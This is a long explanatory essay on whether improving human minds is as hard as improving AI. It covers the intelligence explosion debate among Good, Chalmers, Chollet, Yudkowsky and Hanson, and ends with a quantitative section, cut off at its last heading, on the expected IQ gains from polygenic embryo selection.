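# Is improving human minds as hard as improving AI? Copying, speed and the claim of parity

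## What the claim of parity says

The parity claim is that human intelligence amplification and AI self-improvement are equally difficult. Human intelligence amplification is any method of making people substantially better at solving hard problems. Candidates include drugs, brain implants, gene editing and choosing among embryos in fertility treatment. AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better ones.

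The claim has a pessimistic and an optimistic form. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2013), gave the pessimistic one. He observed that high-IQ adults do not get smarter over time, even those who devote their lives to studying intelligence. "If they can't do it, who can?" he asked, and he saw no reason to expect that a machine would manage it. If he is right, nobody needs to plan for machines that rapidly outpace their makers. The optimistic form holds that people can do to themselves whatever machines can do to themselves. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) described humans as organic robots who will rewrite their own "source code" and reach superintelligence that way. On this view, people might keep pace with machines.

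### What counts as improving a mind

Enhancement can improve either an existing person or a successor. An adult who took a drug that sharpens memory would remain the same person, with the same experience and a little more ability. Choosing an embryo changes no existing person. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that the resulting child has to learn everything from the beginning, remembering nothing of what the parents knew.

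A population can also improve without anyone in it becoming remarkable. One reader who replied to Caplan mentioned parents who protect their children from lead poisoning and iodine deficiency. Average scores on intelligence tests did rise from generation to generation through the middle half of the twentieth century. This rise is known as the Flynn effect, and Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, call its causes still mysterious. Another of Caplan's readers counted pencil and paper, computers and competent organisations as ways people already enhance their intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also allows that a brain in a sophisticated enough environment forms an "extended mind" that can do far more than the brain alone.

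Caplan's evidence is about individuals who fail to raise their own scores. AI developers mostly do something different, and understanding it requires knowing what a model is.

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a comparatively short program uses to turn an input into an output. Training produces the weights. A language model's weights start out random. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This happens an enormous number of times, and developers then add further rounds that reward useful answers. Inference is running the finished model to do work, normally without changing the weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Both stages use computing power, or "compute", but a laboratory can be short of compute for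 one and not the other, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats training compute and inference compute as separate inputs to progress.

All the routes to improvement exist for models too. Developers can train an existing model further, train a new one by a better method, run more copies, or attach a search engine or a notebook. Better training methods have mattered most so far, and using one is more like raising a cleverer child than improving an adult. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700. Learning on the job, the usual way humans improve, contributed very little to models' improvement until recently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scored models on a range of human cognitive abilities, put their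 long-term memory storage near 0%.

### What IQ measures, and why it fits machines badly

Any claim that two improvements are equal needs a scale. The usual scale for people is IQ. Test designers convert raw scores so that the population's scores form a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. About two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130.

The scale rests on the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, even those that look very different. General cognitive ability, or *g*, is what the tests measure in common. Deary and colleagues report that it accounts for about 40% of the differences in scores when people of widely varying ability take a varied set of tests. Two different sets of tests give nearly the same *g*, and scores predict school results well and job performance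 moderately. Nobody knows why scores on different tests are correlated. Deary and colleagues also stress that *g* leaves out a great deal that matters about people.

An IQ score is a rank. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* points out that these scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they put people in order, but a ten-point gap at one place on the scale need not be the same gap in ability as ten points elsewhere. The scale has no true zero either, so "10% more IQ" has no clear meaning. One of Caplan's readers wondered what an IQ of 500 would mean. Taken literally, it is almost 27 standard deviations above the mean, a rank that no human population is large enough to contain. Test designers also compare people with others of their own age, so a child who learns a great deal between ten and twenty can finish with the same IQ. The flat score that Caplan pointed to is therefore compatible with large gains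 in what a person can do.

The problem is worse for machines, because abilities that go together in people need not go together in a model. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adapted parts of a standard adult IQ test for a range of AI models. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile (an IQ of roughly 130 or more) on verbal comprehension and working memory, and below the 1st percentile (an IQ below roughly 65) on perceptual reasoning. An average of these scores could be near 100, the score of an ordinary adult, even though none of the three abilities is near that level.

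Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving human tests to AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. They require measurement invariance, meaning that test-takers with the same underlying ability must have the same chances of each score, whichever group they come from. Until someone shows that this holds across people and models, we can't interpret a model's IQ score as we would a person's. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also raises the concern that a model's training data may overlap with the test.

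Researchers have proposed replacements. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets out a profile of ten cognitive faculties, each compared with a sample of people. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* argues for scales with a true zero, on which a task at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. To compare improvements, it is often enough to count how many problems of a fixed kind a mind solves in a given time.

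### Good's argument and Chalmers's two explosions

The parity claim is largely a reply to an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. He had sketched it in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that a good enough machine could start designing a better one. The 1965 version defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. According to the extracts at organism.earth, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not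 refute his argument.

Chalmers identified a crucial assumption in the reasoning, which he named the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false. A 10% gain in one generation might allow only a 5% gain in the next and 2.5% in the one after that, or more intelligent systems might not be much better designers. Caplan similarly objected that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's "unquestionably" because ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short.

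Good's logic applies to people as well as machines. It implies that people clever enough to improve people could start an intelligence explosion of their own, which is more or less Pearce's position. Chalmers grants that enhanced brains might begin one, but he expects them to be "at best a first stage", since a biological core probably limits both speed and design.

He also saw that the argument need not depend on a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only a capacity that can be used to increase itself, as programming skill might be if better programs write still better programs, and other capacities people care about that increase along with it. The second condition does not follow from the first, since greater skill at programming might bring progress in science but no wisdom.

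Speed is something else again. Chalmers stipulates that a mind which merely runs faster is not thereby more intelligent, and so he separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that designers double the speed of computers every two years, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

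2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which point speed would have passed every finite limit. Physics forbids that ending, as Chalmers says, but the process could still go a long way before it stopped. Either explosion could happen without the other. Machines might get faster for decades and never have a better idea, or better and better minds might arrive at a steady, slow pace. In a footnote Chalmers mentions a possible "population explosion" too, a rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers, which requires no machine to be cleverer or quicker than the last.

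### Three readings of "equally hard"

Someone who says that improving people is as hard as improving AI may be making any of three claims.

- **Per step.** Raising the ability of one mind by a given amount takes the same effort, meaning researchers' time, money and failed attempts, whether the mind is a person or a model.
- **Per year.** Human and machine ability can rise at the same rate by the calendar. This depends on effort and also on cycle time, the calendar time from starting one improvement to being able to use it for the next.
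- **In total effect.** A successful improvement adds as much to the work a civilisation can do in the one case as in the other. Here the number of minds that receive the gain matters, and so does the amount of work each of them gets through.

Caplan's observation about people who study intelligence bears on the per-step reading. It is not enough to justify his dismissal of superintelligence, because machines that were no easier to improve than people could still transform a civilisation if they were far more numerous. Enhanced people could keep pace with AI only if there were parity per year or in total effect, not just parity per step.

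An invented case shows how the readings differ. Ruth is an engineer who solves 100 design problems a year. An AI model, running as a single copy, also solves 100 a year, of the same kind and to the same standard. Ten researchers spend a year looking for a treatment suited to Ruth's brain, while another ten look for a change to the model's training. The two teams have equal budgets and equal chances of failure, and both succeed. Ruth now solves 110 problems a year, and so does each copy of the model, so parity per step is exactly true.

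Ruth's doctors will not build a second treatment on the first until they have watched her for nine more years to confirm that the gain lasts and does no harm. The model's developers finish their tests within the first year and then start the next round. Parity per year is therefore false, even if every round takes the same effort and yields another 10%. After ten years, Ruth would still solve 110 problems a year, while a copy of the model would solve 100 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 259.

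Parity in total effect is also false, because there is only one Ruth and the model can be copied. If the developers run 1,000 copies, the first 10% gain adds 10 problems a year in Ruth's case and 10,000 in the model's, so parity in total effect would have been false even if both sides had stopped after one round.

These results depend on the numbers chosen, and other numbers reverse them. If Ruth's treatment were a cheap pill that worked equally well for a million engineers like her, the human gain would be 10 million problems a year, compared with the model's 10,000. If the model's gains shrank as Chalmers describes, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, ten annual rounds would leave it only about 21% better than at the start, and its short cycle would have helped little. And if the developers had hardware for only one copy, the first improvement would add 10 problems a year, the same as Ruth's.

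## Arguments that humans and machines face the same difficulty

### Whether clever people make themselves cleverer

Caplan's remark about people who study intelligence illustrates a wider point in his Econlib post. He trusts observation over imagination, and he sees no sign that more intelligent creatures of any kind tend to raise their own intelligence. He answers the prediction that machines will do so with "I'll believe it when I see it."

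Several of the readers who replied accepted the observation but explained it differently. One wrote that clever people have no effective way to change how their brains work, whereas a machine with access to its own source code would have one. If so, intelligence researchers fail because they lack that kind of access, and their failure isn't evidence about minds in general. The argument is weaker for present-day AI, because a trained model is mostly weights, which may be nearly as hard to edit usefully as neurons.

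Another reader, Carl, argued that if engineers ever build human-level AI, they will have done so through research that makes machines more intelligent, so they will already have a working method. Going past the human level would then mean taking that research a bit further, with help from cheap AI labour. Nobody has a comparable method for brains, which evolved and came with no instructions. Carl's argument assumes that the method would keep working beyond the human level. A method based only on imitating people might stall once there were no better people to imitate.

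The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made an argument close to Caplan's in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", which *The New Yorker* published on 31 March 2021. If people could use their intelligence to increase it, those with an IQ of 100 should know how to reach 120, and those at 120 should know how to go higher. Nobody knows how to do this. There is also no evidence that the ability appears at a much higher level, such as an IQ of 300, or that a mind above that level could improve itself more than once.

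Chiang is right that people can't make themselves more intelligent. But the people who made language models hundreds of times cheaper to train to a given standard did so without becoming any cleverer, so designers can improve another kind of mind without knowing how to improve minds like their own. Caplan and Chiang both argue that each step of improvement is as hard for machines as for people. Both offer good evidence about people, but neither offers evidence that machines are equally hard to improve.

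Some of Caplan's readers pointed to gains that need no new design, without addressing whether each step of improvement is as hard for machines as for humans. A machine could run at 100 times the speed. Developers could copy their most capable system, bringing the population's average ability close to its maximum. One reader remarked that a trillion machines are much easier to imagine than a trillion people. These gains don't let any single mind solve problems it couldn't already solve given enough time, so they count against parity in total effect but not against parity per step.

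### Intelligence and its surroundings

In "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, rejected the idea that a mind can have more intelligence regardless of its situation. He argued that all intelligence is specialised. A human brain is specialised for the problem of being human, and he doubted that one placed in an octopus at the bottom of the ocean would survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence. Improving a brain alone would therefore achieve little, like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else. This would apply to both an engineer's brain and an AI system, so Chollet's argument supports parity per step more directly than Caplan's does.

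Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, answered Chollet's essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published the reply. They disagree partly about the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Chollet cited the theorem as proof that general intelligence cannot exist.

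Yudkowsky's answer uses coin tosses. Suppose someone wants to predict a coin that may be biased, without knowing which way. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for doing so. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule gives a ½ chance of heads before any tosses, and 151/227, or about two thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. In the situation the theorem describes, every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, so past tosses carry no information about the next one and the rule is useless. Where coins do have biases, the rule works for all of them, so it is more general than a fixed bet that heads will come up 73% of the time. A person is more general still. If the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person soon spots the pattern and can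 then predict every toss.

Our world has regularities, so one mind can be more general than another in it. People have walked on the Moon, for example, though evolution didn't prepare them for it. The "no free lunch" theorem therefore doesn't support Chollet's argument. He is still right that a mind has to learn from its surroundings, and that this takes time.

Yudkowsky accepted that some experience is necessary but disputed how much. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no record of human games. Within three days it was far better than any human player, although people had been accumulating knowledge of Go for many generations. Go is a favourable case because its rules are exact and every game ends with a clear winner, whereas a new theory in biology can't be tested as quickly or as clearly. Yudkowsky accepted that someone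 might distinguish Go from the wider problems people solve, but he had not seen anyone do so convincingly.

Chollet also argued that if the quality of a brain were what mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would solve the great outstanding problems and gain exceptional control over their circumstances, and in his view they don't. Yudkowsky replied that the differences among people are too small to settle the matter. Nobody has ever had a brain 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster, and a genius can't have much mental machinery that other people lack. If a new ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, the chance of inheriting all ten would be (½)¹⁰, about one in 1,000, and evolution can hardly favour such a rare combination. Complex abilities must therefore be nearly universal in a species before anything can build on them. Yudkowsky added that the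 cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, and that it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that no human could reach the Moon.

That seems right to me as a criticism of Chollet, but it is not an argument for machines in particular.

 If the existing human range is a poor guide to what minds can do, heavily enhanced people might go far beyond it too.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two on his blog in December 2017. He agreed with Chollet that the individuals who changed history seldom did it by intelligence alone, and he mentioned the prodigy William James Sidis, whose story he called rather sad. But he thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. He therefore rejected parity between humans and machines in their total effect, without assuming that any machine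 would be cleverer than a person.

### Civilisations and their tools

No human could build an AI system alone. It takes a civilisation, with its books, computers and universities, and Chollet concluded that a superhuman AI would be no more able to build its successor alone. Chiang likewise argued that recursive improvement happens to civilisations, not individuals. *Until Its Time Comes* criticised Chiang's essay but mostly agreed with him on this point, citing the medieval scholar Bernard of Chartres, who described his contemporaries as standing on the shoulders of giants.

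MIRI's reply cites a 1999 chess game as a counterexample. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky argues that the crowd lost because speech connects brains too slowly for people to combine their thinking well. But chess may be unusually hard to divide among many people, and building AI can be divided, since large teams do it.

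A better answer is that AI need not be one individual either. If improvement happens in populations rather than individuals, the fair comparison is between a population of people and a population of AI systems, each with its own tools and records. Chollet's and Chiang's point then becomes a question about numbers, speed and coordination, which all concern total effect.

Chollet went further and claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same. They would spend much of their time waiting for experiments, so he guessed that progress might speed up 50 times rather than 1,000. He guessed that making only the computers 1,000 times faster would speed it up at most five times. Chollet's claim implies that faster thinking alone would barely speed up progress.

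The economist Robin Hanson made the case for tools and institutions in 2008, in a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. People have always used tools to make better tools. Hanson's examples included Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computers. Hanson treated AI as a possible successor to farming and industry, each of which suddenly increased the rate of economic growth, and he used those earlier changes to estimate how large the next one might be. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), he said the estimate was for the next big innovation, which might not be full AI.

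Yudkowsky, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, called the comparison between a self-improving AI and Engelbart's mouse "flabbergasting". He distinguished the thing that does the improving from the things it improves. Farmers, engineers and physicists have transformed the world, but a modern physicist's brain has the same parts as the first farmers' brains. Yudkowsky thought writing and science changed how people use their brains enough to divide history into epochs, but they barely changed the brain itself. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, did not then always reason by it.

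Yudkowsky used a wheelbarrow to illustrate the difference between human progress and AI self-improvement. A labourer who pushes it at a constant speed c covers a distance x = ct, which grows linearly. If the speed were instead proportional to the distance already covered, so that dx/dt = kx, the distance would grow exponentially. He compared human history to a labourer of fixed strength who keeps finding better roads, and an AI that redesigned itself to a labourer who keeps getting stronger. He expected an AI too weak to improve itself to get nowhere, and one above some threshold to improve very quickly.

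Chiang's essay contains a good test of this distinction, a puzzle about compilers that Yudkowsky had raised with Hanson in 2008. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer with a poor compiler writes the code for a better one. The old compiler translates that code into a new compiler that produces fast software but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler did the translating. The programmer then has the new compiler translate its own code, and gets one that both runs fast and produces fast software. Doing it again changes nothing, since the same code translated in the same way gives the same program. The process stops because a compiler can translate code but cannot design a better compiler. Someone has to rewrite the code, and the dispute is about what happens when an AI system can do that.

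Hanson answered that everything then depends on which innovations count as improving the improver. Economists already study which changes raise growth rates and which only raise output once, and he trusted concepts that thousands of researchers had used for decades more than a new distinction. He had a point, because by Yudkowsky's own account writing and science fed back into human thinking a little. AI therefore differs in degree, and only measuring the returns to AI research can show by how much.

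Hanson's history supports a version of parity per year, in which people and their tools improve together. It is less reassuring for people who hope to keep up with AI, because AI is one of those tools. The novelist Greg Egan has suggested that people with the right software could stay level with AI systems. A participant in the forum discussion *What To Do* objected that this assumes people will always manage to get the software they need when they need it, and use it properly.

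### Whether the gains level off

Caplan's other objection, that self-reinforcing processes level off, would apply even to a mind that could improve itself repeatedly. Chollet agreed, and added that some other part of the system always becomes the bottleneck. He gave science as an example, judging that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

One of Caplan's readers replied that a process of improvement can reach a very high level before it stops. That level depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If the first round adds 10 units of ability and every later round adds half as much as the one before, the total approaches 20. If every later round adds 90% as much as the one before, the total approaches 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Carl thought the limit was high for brains as well as machines. A brain with ten times as many neurons would be far outside the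 range anyone has observed, and no living person has every genetic variant that favours intelligence. Another reader agreed with Caplan, arguing that neurons already work at the scale of single molecules, with an energy efficiency silicon cannot approach, so machines would soon reach physical limits too.

More recent theory supports Caplan to a degree. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Such growth requires the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. But growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity at a fixed date, and that would be enough for AI to outpace people. Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on infinite growth either. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that his core argument would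 hold even if the rise took two years instead of a week.

Barak disagreed with Chollet about science. He argued that progress has accelerated because scientists use its results to make further progress, as when quantum physics helps engineers build new computers. Yudkowsky broadly accepted Chollet's view that recent science had not sped up, but blamed bureaucracy and the fact that every newborn has to learn everything from scratch. He also cited the exponential growth of the world economy as proof that people find ways around bottlenecks. This is a fair reply to the claim that no real system grows exponentially, but it doesn't show that minds improve at such a rate, since the economy also gained workers and machines.

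If Chollet is right that shared bottlenecks set the pace, people and machines could end up improving at the same yearly rate, which is parity per year. Caplan's claim that improvement levels off does not by itself imply this, because two processes can both level off after different total gains, such as 20 units and 100.

### People who rewrite their own genomes

Pearce, who is optimistic about parity, distinguishes two ways people could rewrite their genomes. Parents could choose or edit the genes of their children, who would grow up better able to design the next generation. Adults could also use software to help them alter genes in their own bodies, observe the results and make further changes.

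Pearce expects the gains from the first route to accumulate over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He also grants that software runs much faster than genes change, that anyone can copy it without limit, and that programmers can edit and test it quickly and cheaply. He thus comes close to admitting that parity per year is false for changes passed from parent to child.

His hopes of speed therefore rest on adults who experiment on themselves. He acknowledges that proper trials would take decades because humans live so long, and that researchers would struggle to find comparable subjects because nearly everyone's genome is unique. He expects ethics committees to refuse most proposals and enthusiasts to go ahead without permission. Those enthusiasts might run into side effects. In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved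 in learning. The mice learned better, but they also seem to have become more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might want a second alteration to dull the pain, then perhaps a third to correct for the second, and the number of possible interactions would rise quickly.

Pearce proposes first simulating many combinations with "narrow" AI, meaning AI built for particular tasks. This would shorten the search, but someone would still have to live with the result for years before anyone knew whether it was safe. It would also make the pace of human improvement depend on progress in AI, so it is very unlikely to help people overtake AI.

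Pearce's confidence also rests partly on his definition of full superintelligence, which includes consciousness and the ability to take another being's point of view. He believes that ordinary digital computers will never have a unified consciousness, though he admits that his explanation, which involves quantum effects in the brain, is not a mainstream view. By his definition, enhanced people could have the greater total effect however many problems machines solved. If total effect is measured by problems solved, his essay supports parity only in the very long run, and only if people are still able to compete by then.

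### Whether people are the easier place to start

Some people reject parity for the opposite reason. They think improving human beings would be easier and safer than building a mind from nothing. The brain already works, and a decent person who became cleverer would probably still be decent. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes biological enhancement as likely to succeed after enough small advances in existing technology, and the path to AI as less clear, with sudden jumps that might occur along the way.

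In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued against assuming that enhancing human intelligence is easier than building AI. He first considered a deliberately extreme proposal, which was to scan a human brain into a computer, neuron by neuron, and then upgrade it. The simulation would need far more computing power than the brain has, because it would have to reproduce every accident of biology that affects thinking. By the time anyone could scan a brain so finely, researchers would already have spent some years learning from detailed pictures of its circuits. Upgrading the simulation would also take a thorough understanding of how the brain produces intelligence. He reasoned that somebody would have enough computing power and knowledge to build an AI long before all this was in place. He compared the project to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and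 expected that building the 747 from scratch would be easier.

His other objections apply to more modest methods. The brain did not evolve to be modified, and slight changes in its chemistry can cause serious mental illness. Raising an average person to an IQ of 140 is also a different task from raising a Nobel laureate beyond anything human. The world already has people with an IQ of 140, and if the aim is to solve a problem that defeats today's best minds, he thought it might be more productive to find an exceptional person to work on it. Enhancement could also be slow, since regulators might not approve the experiments and even geniuses need years to learn their field. He also did not accept that enhanced people would necessarily be safe, because the risk of insanity grows as a brain moves further from its natural design, and a brilliant but insane person could do enormous damage.

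Yudkowsky did not claim strong confidence that safe AI was easier to achieve than human enhancement, or less dangerous. He said he might change jobs if some method of enhancement turned out to be easier, safer and powerful enough to matter. But he opposed stopping work on AI safety to wait for cleverer people to do it better, because waiting could be fatal if AI proved easier than enhancement, while the work would have done no harm if AI proved much harder.

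He assumed that improving a mind requires a deep understanding of how it works. That step in his reasoning has since become weaker, because the developers of language models made a lot of progress by training networks whose inner workings they understood poorly. Some kinds of human enhancement may not require that understanding either. For example, a clinic choosing among embryos needs only a reliable statistical link between genes and later test scores.

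## What one round of embryo selection can add

Embryo selection means using the genomes of embryos from fertility treatment to choose which one to implant, without editing their DNA. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) begins with hormones that make several eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects the eggs, and a laboratory fertilises them, grows the embryos for about five days, takes a few cells from each and reads their DNA. The parents then see a ranking of the embryos and decide which one the doctor should transfer to the womb.

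In *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the blogger Scott Alexander recounts how doctors at first picked whichever embryo looked healthiest. Later they tested for a few severe conditions, such as Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis. The newest step is to compare embryos on traits influenced by thousands of genetic variants. By 2026 several American companies sold such comparisons. WYSU (2026) reported that Orchid Health calculated only health risks, while Herasight also predicted height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics added traits such as acne and left-handedness.

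The companies predict these traits with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The geneticist Sasha Gusev explains in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* how researchers build one. They collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and measure how strongly each variant is associated with higher test scores. The strength of that association determines the variant's weight, and a person's polygenic score is the sum of the weights of the variants they carry. Most of the weighted variants have no effect themselves but lie close to one that does.

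A variant can also be associated with high test scores because it is more common in educated families, where parents pass on both their genes and their circumstances. Gusev cites a study in which a polygenic score accounted for 12% of the variation in how long people stayed at school, but only 5% once the researchers took the parents' education into account. This kind of family background helps predict differences between strangers, but not between siblings, who have the same parents. Since a couple's embryos are siblings, choosing among them depends on the within-family effect, which is how well the score predicts differences between brothers and sisters.

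### The expected gain

The expected gain in IQ from implanting the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, compared with an average embryo from the same parents, is

gain = E(*n*) × 0.71 × *b* × 15.

E(*n*) is the expected largest value among *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

The 0.71 accounts for siblings differing less than strangers. Each parent passes on a random half of their DNA, so if couples pair up at random, the variance in a polygenic score among siblings is half the variance in the population. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the standard deviation among siblings is √½, or about 0.71, times the population's.

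The within-family effect, *b*, is the expected difference in ability, in standard deviations, between two siblings whose scores differ by one population standard deviation. Multiplying by 15 converts the result into IQ points.

Researchers at Herasight published an estimate of 0.448 for *b* in 2026. With ten embryos, the gain is then

1.539 × 0.707 × 0.448 × 15 = 7.3 IQ points.

Other estimates of *b* give quite different answers, as the table shows.

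| Within-family effect | 2 embryos | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 20 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.448 (Herasight, corrected for test error) | 2.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.355 (Herasight, UK test scores as measured) | 2.1 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 0.15 (British twins, tested at about 25) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Each extra embryo adds less than the one before. On the highest estimate, going from five embryos to ten adds 1.8 points, and going from ten to twenty adds 1.6. A hundred embryos, far more than any couple gets from a round of treatment, would bring the gain to only about 12 points. A better score raises the gain in proportion to *b*, so doubling *b* doubles the gain.

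Seven points is a little under half a standard deviation. Nobody would notice it in conversation, but it would noticeably raise the share of children with very high scores. If a large group of families had children with an average IQ of 100, about 2% of the children would score above 130. If each child gained 7.3 points, about 6% would.

### Where the highest estimate comes from

Herasight's researchers built their score mainly from UK Biobank, a database with the DNA and health records of about half a million British volunteers. They left siblings out of the data used to build the score, then tested it on 4,642 pairs of those siblings to see whether the one with the higher score had also done better on a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. The effect was 0.355 within families and 0.406 among unrelated people, so the score kept most of its predictive power within families.

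They repeated the exercise on 736 pairs of siblings and non-identical twins in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which follows American children from the age of nine or ten. The children had taken ten tests, which the researchers combined into one measure of general ability. The within-family effect was 0.363, though with so few pairs the true figure could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

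Neither number is 0.448. The researchers arrived at that by correcting for error in the tests. The UK Biobank test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and when people sit it twice, their two results correlate at just 0.607. Luck and tiredness on the day make any real link between genes and ability look weaker. The standard remedy is to divide by the square root of the test's reliability:

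0.355 / √0.607 = 0.456.

The ABCD tests were more reliable, at 0.803, and the same correction raises the ABCD estimate to 0.408. Averaging the two corrected estimates, with more weight on the larger sample, gives 0.448.

The argument for the correction is that a child's genes affect ability and not luck on the day of a test. But the correction assumes that everything that changes between two sittings is noise unrelated to genes, and that everything that stays the same is general ability. A lasting knack for arithmetic, for example, would show up at both sittings without being general ability. The Herasight team addressed this by estimating general ability from several different tests at once, which gave within-family effects of 0.439 in UK Biobank and 0.435 in ABCD. Since two methods agree this closely, the correction is probably sound. If so, 7.3 points is the expected gain in ability, and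 5.8 is roughly the gain that would show up on a test as noisy as UK Biobank's.

Gusev draws the opposite conclusion from noisy tests. He points out that the same person's measured general ability differs by about 8 points, on average, between two sittings a month apart, which is more than he thinks a genetic score could ever account for. That is a good reason for parents not to expect to see the effect in their own child, but it doesn't reduce the average gain across many children.

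The more serious reason to doubt the estimate is that every author works for Herasight and owns shares in it, and the company paid for the research. The authors also withheld the details of how they built the score, because it is a commercial product. All three reviewers asked for those details. After the authors refused, two dropped the request and the third strongly recommended rejection. The editor accepted the paper, with a note saying that outsiders cannot independently verify how much the score predicts, the figure on which the 7.3 points depend.

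As a partial substitute, the authors used a published method and data open to other researchers to build a second, simpler score, and reported that it too kept most of its predictive power within families. This supports their view that the drop within families is small, but it can't confirm how strong the commercial score is.

### Why other estimates are lower

Researchers on the Twins Early Development Study, which recruited families with twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996, found a much larger drop within families. They used a score built from published results and compared non-identical twins, who are as genetically different as other siblings but the same age. Among unrelated people, the score's correlation with general ability rose from 0.20 in childhood to 0.30 at about age 25. Within twin pairs it rose only from 0.12 to 0.15, about half the adult figure for unrelated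 people. For adult height, the correlation within pairs was 87% of that among unrelated people, which suggests that the larger drop has to do with ability and schooling rather than with comparing twins.

With a within-family effect of 0.15, choosing the best of ten embryos adds only about 2.4 IQ points. The twin researchers did not correct the 0.15 for test error, but no plausible correction would raise it to Herasight's estimate.

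The gap exists partly because the twin researchers' score was weaker to begin with, correlating with adult ability at 0.30, compared with 0.41 for Herasight's. It also lost more of its predictive power within families. That larger loss is harder to explain, because Herasight's simpler score drew on much the same published research and lost little when tested in UK Biobank.

One possible reason is that the twins are representative of families in their generation, while UK Biobank's volunteers are better educated than average. When the twin researchers adjusted for the parents' education, jobs and income, the share of the predictive power that remained within families rose from 57% to 78%, averaged over all the measures of ability and schooling. A sample with few poor families might give a figure close to the adjusted one without any adjustment. Herasight's researchers argue that relying on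 volunteers also lowers their own within-family estimate, because people with low genetic scores who still volunteer have probably had other advantages.

The 7.3 points already account for any large drop within families, because Herasight measured the effect among siblings. The twin results still matter because they suggest that a score developed and tested mostly on UK Biobank volunteers might not do as well elsewhere. The ABCD result is encouraging, but it is based on only 736 pairs.

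Older estimates were lower still. When an American company first offered to screen embryos for variants linked to cognitive ability, a team led by the statistical geneticist Shai Carmi of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem studied how much parents could gain. The team found that the strategy would not work very well for the time being, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. In 2019 the team, with Ehud Karavani as first author, put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points. In the formula above, that corresponds to a within-family effect of about 0.15 with ten embryos or 0.2 with five. If Herasight is right, better scores have since more than doubled the gain, even before any correction for test error.

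### Whether the scores can get much better

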